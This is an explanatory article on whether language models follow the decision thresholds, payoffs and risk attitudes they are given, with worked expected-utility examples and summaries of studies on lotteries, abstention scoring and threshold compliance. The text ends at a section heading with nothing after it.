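# Do language models follow the decision rules and payoffs they are given when choosing under uncertainty?

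## What would it mean for a model to follow a stated decision rule?

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to prompts. People ask these models for facts and prose, but also for decisions, such as whether to screen a patient for a disease, block a payment, or give an answer that may be wrong. The person asking often has a view on how to handle the uncertainty and can state it in the prompt. They can set a threshold ("Act only if the probability is above 20%"), compare the possible errors ("A missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm"), or list the points for right, wrong and blank answers and ask for the highest expected score.

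Several research groups have given models instructions like these and compared the models' choices with those the instructions require. Working out the required choice takes only a little decision theory and simple algebra. The harder parts are deciding which probability to use and distinguishing a model that disobeys the instruction from one that obeys it but estimates the probability badly.

### Expected value, utility and belief

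Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on the theory, uses the case of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the walker prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

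$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and the walker assigns a utility of 5 to carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 from taking it, so the walker should leave it. The outcomes are ranked in the same order in both cases, so the choice also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which act has the higher expected utility.

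Expected value is the same weighted average taken over whatever the problem counts in, such as points or money. It can favour a different choice than expected utility does. In Bernoulli's 1738 example, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so a rich man has good reason to buy it. A pauper has good reason to refuse, because each further ducat matters less to a person than the one before, and he would be staking the ducats that matter most. A chooser who prefers a safer option to a gamble with a higher expected value is risk-averse, and one who considers only expected value is risk-neutral.

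The probabilities in the formula are usually degrees of belief. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists call it choice under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, and choice under uncertainty when the chooser has to supply them. A model faces risk when it reads "this lottery pays out 30% of the time", and uncertainty when it has to judge from a patient's record how likely a disease is. Here, "belief" means the probability that a model assigns to an event, as the model reports it or as a tester infers it from its outputs, without any claim that the model has an inner life.

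### The threshold for a yes-or-no choice

Take a choice between acting and holding back, where acting is right if some event is true and holding back is right if it is false. Two errors are possible. Acting when the event is false is a false positive, or false alarm, and costs c_FP. Holding back when the event is true is a false negative, or missed case, and costs c_FN. Right choices cost nothing. If the chooser believes the event with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when the former is no larger than the latter, which rearranges to

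$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the two actions have equal expected cost. It depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). An instruction that only ranks the errors ("missing a case is worse than a false alarm") implies only that the threshold is below 50%.

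*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this formula. In one case, a university must decide whether to offer academic support to a 27-year-old student who entered ranked 120th of 200, has no scholarship, and has passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or about 0.091. Someone who estimates that probability at 15% should offer support, because its expected cost is 0.85 × 100 = 85, while the expected cost of withholding it is 0.15 × 1,000 = 150.

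With that record, most readers would put the chance far above 15%, and the right choice is clear almost without arithmetic. The arithmetic matters once the two costs are swapped. The threshold becomes 0.909, and someone who is 85% sure that the student will drop out should now hold back, because the expected cost is 85 for holding back and 150 for intervening. A model that intervenes whenever a student seems very likely to drop out would be right in the original case and wrong in the swapped one. A test of rule-following therefore has to vary the costs while holding the evidence fixed.

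In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general version of the formula for machine learning, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities and a table of costs. Elkan recommends training the classifier to estimate probabilities, then explicitly computing the decision from them as a separate step. A language model that reads the evidence and the costs in one prompt has to estimate the probabilities and make the decision at the same time.

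### One rule in several formats

Prompts rarely present the threshold in the form just derived. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) wrote matched sets of three prompts that imply the same threshold for a risk-neutral chooser. In their medical version, one prompt states that the patient should be screened for chronic kidney disease if the probability of disease, p, is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when 4p − (1 − p) is at least zero, so p must be at least 20%. The third specifies that failing to screen a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one. For a bet that wins r points or loses 1, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

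Answering a question is the same kind of choice. The act is giving an answer, the event is that the answer is right, and holding back is abstaining, such as by replying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points (the error penalty) and abstaining earns 0, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)λ, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This score is positive only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

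If a model is 80% sure of its answer and the penalty is 2, the threshold is 0.667 and the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the model should answer. At a penalty of 8, the threshold is 0.889 and the expected score is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, so the model should abstain. At a penalty of 4, the threshold is exactly 0.8 and the expected score is zero, the same as for abstaining, so a tester should not count either choice as a mistake unless the wording of the rule breaks the tie.

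A penalty can also be calculated from a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating confidence targets in evaluations by telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because mistakes lose t/(1 − t) points. The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, when the formula gives 3. A prompt that copied the printed pair would contain two conflicting rules. A model 70% sure of its answer would have to abstain under the threshold, but under the penalty of 2 it would gain an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points by answering.

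*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests open models on a later version of the proposal, which rewards abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering has an expected score of p, so it beats abstaining when p exceeds t. This is the same decision rule as in the penalty version, because subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. However, the differences between scores are smaller when abstention is rewarded. When t is 0.9, a right answer scores only 0.1 more than an abstention, compared with 1 more in the penalty version, so a badly chosen set of answers can still score close to the best possible result.

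| What the prompt states | Act or answer when the belief exceeds | Version for a 20% threshold | Version for a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold t | t | 20% | 75% |
| A bet that wins r and loses 1 | 1/(r + 1) | wins 4 | wins 1/3 |
| A missed case costs r times a false alarm | 1/(r + 1) | 4 times | 1/3 as much |
| Right answer 1, wrong answer −λ, abstention 0 | λ/(1 + λ) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 3 |
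| Right answer 1, wrong answer 0, abstention t | t | t = 0.2 | t = 0.75 |

The idea of a machine that declines to answer when it is too likely to be wrong goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Under its reject rule, a classifier abstains whenever the expected loss from its best guess exceeds a fixed loss for abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of d, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − d.

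A chooser with a third option, such as passing the case to a human, needs two thresholds. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a referral. Holding back has the lowest expected penalty when the chooser's probability that the case is real is below 12.5%, acting does when it is above 50%, and referral does in between. Medicine has used the same construction for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold between withholding treatment and ordering a test, and another between ordering a test and treating without one.

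### Four things inside one score

A model's total score is a poor guide to whether it followed a scoring rule. For example, a test might have 100 questions and a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, which makes the threshold 80%. A model that answers every question and gets 50 right finishes on 50 − 200 = −150 points, while leaving every question blank would have earned zero.

Three explanations could account for the total of −150, and each calls for a different fix. The model may have assigned each of its answers a 90% probability of being right. In that case it followed the rule, and the fault lies in its calibration, the agreement between the probabilities it assigns and how often it is right. Or it may have assigned a probability of 50% on every question, which was accurate, and answered anyway, which is a failure to apply the rule. Or another line in the prompt may have asked for a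 short answer and nothing else, and the model treated "I don't know" as not allowed.

The total score also depends on how much the model knows. With enough knowledge to get 95 answers right, the model would have scored 95 − 20 = 75 points even if it had ignored the penalty. A model that has no relevant knowledge and no confidence in its answers follows the rule perfectly by declining all 100 questions, but it scores zero. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether a model followed the rule.

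Moon makes a similar distinction by asking what a model needs to benefit from following a threshold. It must be allowed to abstain, it must apply the threshold to the probability that its answer is correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it. Separately, the model's knowledge limits how many points it could score even if it decided perfectly.

### Whose probability counts

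A model complies when it chooses the action that the stated rule or payoffs require given its own belief. A model with absurd beliefs may therefore comply while doing harm. Suppose a warden is ordered to evacuate a campsite if the chance of a flood is above 20%, believes it is 5%, and stays put. If hydrologists put the chance at 60%, the warden is a bad forecaster but has still followed the order. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision-maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. Grading choices against the true probability would test forecasting and obedience together, so a failing grade would not show which of them to fix.

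The choice alone doesn't show whether the model followed the rule either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that the same choice can fit different costs under different beliefs. Suppose a prompt makes a missed case 4 times as costly as a false alarm, and the model declines to screen a patient. The model complied if it put the patient's chance of having the disease at 10%, but if it put the chance at 40%, it acted as though a missed case were at most 1.5 times as costly as a false alarm.

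Testers therefore need to know the model's belief, which they mainly get by asking for it or inferring it from behaviour. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues show the model the evidence without any actions or payoffs, ask for a probability five times and average the replies. They then open a fresh conversation in which the model reports a probability and makes its choice together, because the belief may change once the stakes are included. Smolin and Wilder instead infer the belief. They ask a model 16 different questions about each case, some requesting a probability and most a decision, and look for the single hidden number that best accounts for the replies.

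Asking the model for its probability is simpler, but the reported number may have little to do with what drives the choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* offers a way to check. If the reported probability captures everything relevant that the model drew from a patient's record, then also knowing the model's action should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. If it does, the report left something out. Measurement error can also make a model appear to break the rule. A model that reports 22% but does not act when the threshold is 20% may have reported a slightly different number from the one it used to decide, though a report of 70% would be much harder to explain this way.

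Some violations can be detected without measuring the model's beliefs. Moon notes that raising the threshold cannot increase a compliant model's coverage, the share of questions it answers, as long as its beliefs do not depend on the threshold. Such a model also cannot answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%. Passing this check is weak evidence of compliance, since a model that always abstains also passes.

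### When a departure counts as disobedience

Even when we know what a model believes, a choice that departs from a formula counts as disobedience only if the prompt told the model to choose as the formula does. "Screen if the probability is at least 20%" is an instructed rule, a decision procedure that the prompt spells out. A model that believes the probability is 30% and declines to screen has broken it. The betting prompt from the same set gives only stated payoffs, a gain and a loss, and then asks "would you recommend accepting this bet?" It doesn't tell the model to be risk-neutral, and Smolin and Wilder remark that risk aversion could explain different behaviour in the betting format.

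If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, a model that is 80% sure of its answer gains 0.4 points on average by answering. But if the model treats a loss of 2 points as being as bad as a loss of 5, it values answering at 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, and it abstains. That choice is coherent if the prompt only lists the payoffs, but wrong if the prompt says "maximise expected points", because that means averaging the points themselves. Kalai and colleagues' wording removes the ambiguity by stating the threshold alongside the penalty. Prompts that state error costs fall somewhere between. If "cost" already means how bad the error is, all things considered, a risk attitude has little left to change; if it means a sum of money, risk aversion can still reasonably change the choice, as it does for Bernoulli's pauper.

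People also disagree about whether a chooser given only payoffs makes a mistake by being risk-averse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. But anyone who prefers smaller losses has a stronger reason to abstain when the penalty is 8 than when it is 2. Risk aversion therefore can't justify a model's abstaining at 2 and answering at 8 if the question and the model's belief are the same.

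A model that departs from the formula in a systematic way behaves as if it had its own cost weights, and the weights that best explain its choices are its revealed preference. Its stated preference is the answer it gives when asked what it values or which objective it uses, which may differ from its revealed preference. We can infer only relative weights from choices, such as the cost of a missed case divided by that of a false alarm, because doubling every cost would not change the choices.

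## Do models choose well when every probability and payoff is given?

When a prompt states every probability and payoff in a lottery, the model doesn't need to rely on its own beliefs. The prompt might offer £4 for certain or a 50% chance of £10, and the model only has to compute and choose. A model that can't do this reliably is unlikely to apply a threshold well to a probability it must first estimate, so some question-answering tests include a pure gamble as a control. But most lottery prompts only ask which option the model prefers, so a cautious choice doesn't break an instruction.

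### From the Allais paradox to reasoning models

Researchers took their first lotteries from experiments on people. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of a paradox due to the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer 2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. Taking a 66% chance of 2,400 away from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500, and most people now prefer the chance of 2,500. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first choice requires

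$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$$

and the second requires the reverse. Psychologists call the extra pull of a guaranteed outcome the certainty effect. In 2023 Binz and Schulz put problems of this kind to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and found a certainty effect there too.

Since then, developers have trained many models to work through mathematical problems before answering, and this seems to affect their choices between lotteries a good deal. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with *economicus*, an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. Seven were widely used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, seven were open models, and six were snapshots from the training of Olmo 3, an open model family.

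The test rests on three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96 (expected values 33 and 32.64)
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain (4,000 and 3,500)
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4 (0.70 and 0.80)

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. The prompt either stated the probabilities or showed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same gamble. It called for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Counting both orders of the options, each model answered 324 questions ten times each.

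The gambles are similar but not identical to the classic ones, to make memorised answers less likely. However, the first pair is the reduced Allais pair with both prizes divided by 25, so a model that had memorised the textbook answer might still repeat it.

### What separates the two groups

Ge and colleagues recorded how often each model picked a given option in each version of the question, then correlated these rates between models. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*, while the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations with it below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

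Changing the order of the options, or turning gains into losses, had little effect on the reasoning models' choices but often changed the conversational models' choices. Both changes affected people less than they affected the conversational models, which is evidence against explaining those models' errors as human biases absorbed from text.

The study fitted the choices with a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gambles. This version raises each payoff to a power σ (1 is risk-neutral, lower values are risk-averse), distorts the probabilities by a parameter γ (1 means no distortion), and adds a decisiveness parameter for how reliably the chooser takes the option it values more. When the prompt stated the probabilities, σ was 0.87 for GPT-5.1, 0.86 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.87 for people. Decisiveness differed far more. On gains, it was 1,000 for GPT-5.1,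 the highest value the fit allowed, compared with 181 for DeepSeek-Chat and 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On losses, it was 0.01 for GPT-4.1, which means its choices were effectively random. These fits suggest that the conversational models have much the same attitude to risk as the reasoning models but apply it less consistently.

That reading depends on the chosen formula. A more standard version of prospect theory fits the human data about as well with σ = 0.04, which would mean extreme risk aversion, and the paper warns against treating the parameters as precise estimates. The three pairs of gambles also don't distinguish mild risk aversion from risk neutrality. If a chooser reads the probabilities correctly and values a payoff x at x^σ, any σ between about 0.73 and 1.24 leads to the same choices as *economicus* in all three pairs. A correlation of 1 therefore shows that the model chooses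 consistently and sensibly, but doesn't establish whether it maximises expected value.

Differences among the open models may point to the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves as a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics has a near-perfect fit and far higher decisiveness. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differ in the same way. The Olmo snapshots show no systematic change in the later training stages, so Ge and colleagues suspect the first stage, in which the model imitates worked examples. However, reasoning models also tend to write more before answering, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of that extra working from the effect of what the model learned.

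### Histories and explanations

When a history of payoffs replaced the stated probabilities, every frontier model moved away from *economicus*. The shift was modest for the frontier reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Most of the open reasoning models also shifted a lot, so reasoning training alone doesn't close what the study calls the description–history gap. People, in contrast, became more like *economicus*.

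A model given a history of draws has to estimate the gamble from that sample as well as choose. In the first pair, the average of 20 draws varies by about 10 from one sample to the next, while the expected values differ by only 0.36, so a history can easily make the worse option look better. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in estimation.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to *economicus*, but asking for a mathematical one often helped less. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed with either, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse with both. The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. Models were told to give "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which encourages them to write the choice first, and arithmetic written after the choice can't improve it. The study didn't compare answering first with explaining first.

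### How often models take the better gamble

Marks and Vollberg (2026) provide more direct evidence from a larger set of simpler gambles. Their paper, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, is mainly about how models rate the feeling of winning or losing money, but they also collected choices from nine models in June 2026. Each prompt offered a 50:50 gamble or a sure amount, with stakes between £0.20 and £12, and asked which the model would prefer. Every model went through 90 such choices 30 times.

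| Model | Takes the gamble when its expected value is higher | When it is lower | When it is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
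| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

The middle column is the most informative because risk aversion cannot explain accepting a gamble with a lower expected value than the sure amount. It can explain refusing a gamble that is only slightly better, and the test contained many such close calls. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the worse gambles. It also refused 17% of the better ones, which a risk-seeking chooser would never do, so neither risk aversion nor risk seeking explains its choices. Whether the gamble had the higher expected value changed Llama 4 Maverick's acceptance rate by only 9 percentage points, compared with almost 97 for GPT-5.2.

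Even among the models that follow expected value closely, most take a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. They show little loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The fitted weight on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across models, compared with a classic human estimate of 2.25.

The rates can also change with what else is in the prompt. When Marks and Vollberg included the record of earlier trials and answers, the share of better gambles Kimi K2.5 took fell from 94% to 74%, and the share of worse ones rose from 10% to 26%. GPT-5 nano hardly changed. When they presented the same kind of bet as a stock purchase, without a record of past trials, Kimi K2.5 was almost perfect. A high score on lotteries presented separately is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will choose in the middle of a long task.

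### Reading a preference from the model's scores

Choice rates show which option a model takes, but a rate near 100% says little about how strongly it prefers that option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, get at the strength by looking one step earlier. Before a model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If u_A and u_B are the logits of the answers "A" and "B", the odds of writing A over B are

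$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A-u_B)/\tau}$$

where the temperature τ is a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists already use this formula. In the standard discrete-choice model, a person picks the option with the highest utility after some random noise, and with noise of a particular shape the choice odds take exactly this form. With human subjects the economist has to estimate the utilities from many choices. With an open model the tester can read off the logits in a single pass. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the study went back to asking the same question repeatedly.

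The mathematics guarantees only the form of the odds. Whether the logits behave like the utilities of the options, as opposed to a liking for the letter A, is something the tester has to check. The study did so on 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return μ and standard deviation s (how widely the return varies), both in percent, and the model replied with one letter. The fitted utility was

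$$V = \mu - \beta\,(s^2+\mu^2)$$

β was positive for every model, which means they were all risk-averse, and it ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference is large enough to change which portfolio a model prefers. For example, if one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, the second has the higher utility only if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. The fitted values therefore imply that Qwen 3 8B would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the safer one. If a user doesn't specify an attitude to risk, the choice depends on the model's own.

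A separate parameter, which measures how sharply the logits respond to a difference in utility, varied about fortyfold across models. For the same two portfolios, the fitted values imply that Gemma 4 31B chooses the one it prefers roughly 90% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only about 53%. This weak response to utility looks like the lack of decisiveness that Ge and colleagues found in conversational models, here measured from the logits.

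Buchanan and Foster then ran six checks on whether these scores hang together as preferences. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Check | What a coherent chooser does | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a higher return with less risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1 for all |
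| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models do well on checks involving returns and risks but badly on checks involving the layout of the menu. When shown two identical portfolios, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose one letter almost every time. Adding a worse third portfolio should change nothing, but it shifted the odds between the original two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in those odds.

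The position bias seems more serious than the study suggests. It does no harm when the portfolios are identical, as the study notes, but it can change the choice between portfolios that are only close. The study also corrected for the bias before testing for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity, by showing each menu in both orders and averaging the results. The perfect scores therefore describe averaged answers, while a user normally sees the answer to a single order. A user could apply the same correction by asking twice with the options swapped.

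### Asking for a risk attitude

In the studies described so far, the models showed attitudes to risk that nobody had asked them to adopt. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to change these attitudes in small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) through prompting, examples and further training.

Prompting appeared to shift risk attitudes as requested on a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With no attitude requested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7, which counts as average on this scale. A prompt asking for an aggressive attitude raised the score to 44.6, and a cautious prompt lowered it to 15.9. Scores for models without instruction training moved in the same directions, but usually by less.

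However, a questionnaire score is only a rough measure of how a model gambles. One item offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option gets the highest risk score, but it also has the highest expected value, at $5,000, so choosing it could reflect either a taste for risk or an attempt to maximise expected value. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' risk attitudes on a survey and on lotteries. Most Anthropic models were relatively risk-tolerant on the survey but relatively risk-averse on the lotteries, while xAI's models ranked similarly on both.

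Wang and colleagues therefore turned to lotteries with a precise target. They picked a utility function, used it to generate choices between pairs of gambles, and put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt as examples. The models' agreement with the target on new gambles didn't improve, however many examples they saw. But the prompt never stated the utility function, so the models had to infer it, which is harder than following an instruction. The result shows that examples are a poor way to convey a risk attitude to these models, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a rule in plain words.

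Further training worked much better. Models fine-tuned on the target's choices matched 58% to 97% of them, depending on the model and the utility function. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, raised the range to between 85% and 98%. Even the target utility function predicted only 94% to almost 100% of the choices, because they included some deliberate randomness. The new attitude carried over to gambles with four options, but with lower accuracy. On a survey covering several areas of life, it mostly changed the answers about money.

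Buchanan and Foster got similar results by training the logits of Llama 3.1 8B directly. They aimed for a β of 0.0001 in one copy of the model and 0.0045 in another, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new menus. Both targets fall just outside the 95% intervals implied by the printed standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster report them as inside. The misses are tiny compared with the untrained model's β of about 0.009. Training also nearly removed the position bias.

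How much a prompt can do depends partly on how exactly it describes the attitude to risk. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a seven-step scale of system prompts, from an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty" to its opposite. Wording like "mild preference" doesn't set a threshold, so a tester can check whether choices move in the right direction between steps, but can rarely call a single choice wrong. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses more exact prompts, which specify how much the model would pay for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The amount is only $4 in the risk-averse prompt and $6 in the risk-seeking one.

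The risk-averse and risk-seeking prompts changed how models bid in second-price auctions, where they should have had no effect. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Whatever their attitude to risk, bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win, not what they pay if they win. The risk-averse prompt increased average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71, and the risk-seeking prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to overbid by 8.40. The models seem to have taken the instruction as a cue to bid low or high, without working out whether it was relevant.

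A prompt can shift risk-taking without mentioning risk. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small models short personality instructions before a set of 1,764 lottery choices. With no instruction, Llama 3.2 3B chose the option with the more variable payoff 54% of the time. Instructions to use "objective logic and consistency" or "empathy and personal values" each cut this to 23%. Qwen2.5 7B also became much more cautious under both. A tester who tried only a cautious prompt on these models could easily mistake the effect of adding any instruction for obedience. This is a good reason to test both prompts that ask for caution and prompts that ask for risk-taking, as Wang and colleagues did.

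### Doing the arithmetic for the model

If a model chooses badly because it doesn't work out the expected payoffs, stating them in the prompt should help. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) includes a prompt variant that does this by adding one sentence with the gamble's expected value and changing nothing else.

Liu and colleagues measured how many of a model's choices change when it is also given the calculated expected payoffs. They trained two versions of each of four small models, one towards the "Thinking" side of the Myers-Briggs personality test and one towards the "Feeling" side, then gave both versions the same gambles with and without these numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the added numbers changed 82.5% of the Thinking version's choices and 50% of the Feeling version's. The Thinking version changed more of its choices in all four models.

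A model that had first chosen by computing expected payoffs would have had no reason to switch, because the probabilities and prizes were the same both times. Random variation can't explain the changes either, because the study set the models to give their most likely answer. So in at least half of the cases, the Llama model didn't base its first choice on a settled comparison of expected payoffs.

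The reported percentages count all changed choices, not just improvements, so they don't show that the models chose better when expected payoffs were printed. A model could switch because the printed payoff saves it some arithmetic or because it suggests that the user considers the figure important. Telling models to choose the higher expected payoff, with and without the printed figures, would help separate these explanations. If the figures still changed many choices, the arithmetic would be the likely cause.

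## Which decision threshold does a model use when it is told one?

A clinic might tell a model to recommend screening whenever a patient's chance of kidney disease is at least 20%. The model then has to estimate that chance from the patient's record, whereas a lottery prompt states the probabilities. To find out whether the model starts recommending screening at 20%, a tester needs both its estimate and its recommendation for many patients. Smolin and Wilder collected both from nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

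### Sixteen prompts for every case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. The medical cases are profiles from a US national health survey, with entries such as age, body mass index and whether the person reports having diabetes. The social cases come from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. Each case is a transcript of a game between language models, cut off at some turn and limited to what one player outside the werewolf team could see. The scientific cases describe two conditions of a survey experiment, and the model forecasts whether Condition A had the higher average response.

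| Domain | Event | What acting means | How often the event is true in the test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | The patient has the disease | Recommend screening | 18.2% |
| Werewolf | The target player is a werewolf | Vote to eliminate that player | 48.2% |
| Forecasting | Condition A has the higher average | Choose A for a new experiment | 39.5% |

Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one as a choice of five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asks for a decision without giving any rule. The other twelve form four triplets, one each for thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Each triplet presents the same decision as a threshold, as a bet, and in terms of how bad each type of error is. In Werewolf, a missed case is a werewolf who escapes the vote, and a false alarm is a vote against an innocent player.

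Low thresholds sometimes require choices that look wrong. At 5%, the forecasting prompt requires the model to choose Condition A even if it is 90% sure that A does no better than B. Choosing B would be sensible but would break the rule, so these prompts are a good test of whether a model follows the threshold it is given.

### One hidden number per case

In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, the reported probability is one of 16 clues to the language model's belief, a hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case. The numerical reports fix the scale: they scatter around z, and their average equals z. Each decision prompt j then has its own curve for how often the model acts at a given belief:

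$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\operatorname{logit}(z)$$

Here logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. Changing α shifts the curve sideways, and β sets its steepness. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a higher belief always makes acting more likely. They then find the curves and the overall spread of beliefs that make the observed replies most probable, averaging over every possible value of z in each case.

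The fitted threshold is the belief at which the model acts half the time. There the left-hand side is zero, which gives

$$z_j^{*} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}}$$

The instructed threshold doesn't enter this calculation, so the fitted one is free to come out anywhere.

Suppose, for example, that the prompt tells the model to screen patients whose risk is at least 20%, and the fit gives α = 1.7 and β = 2. The fitted threshold is then 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. The curve gives a screening rate of 25% at a belief of 20%, 50% at a belief of 30%, and 85% at a belief of 50%. When the model's belief is between 20% and 30%, it therefore breaks the rule more often than it follows it.

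### Does one number predict the replies?

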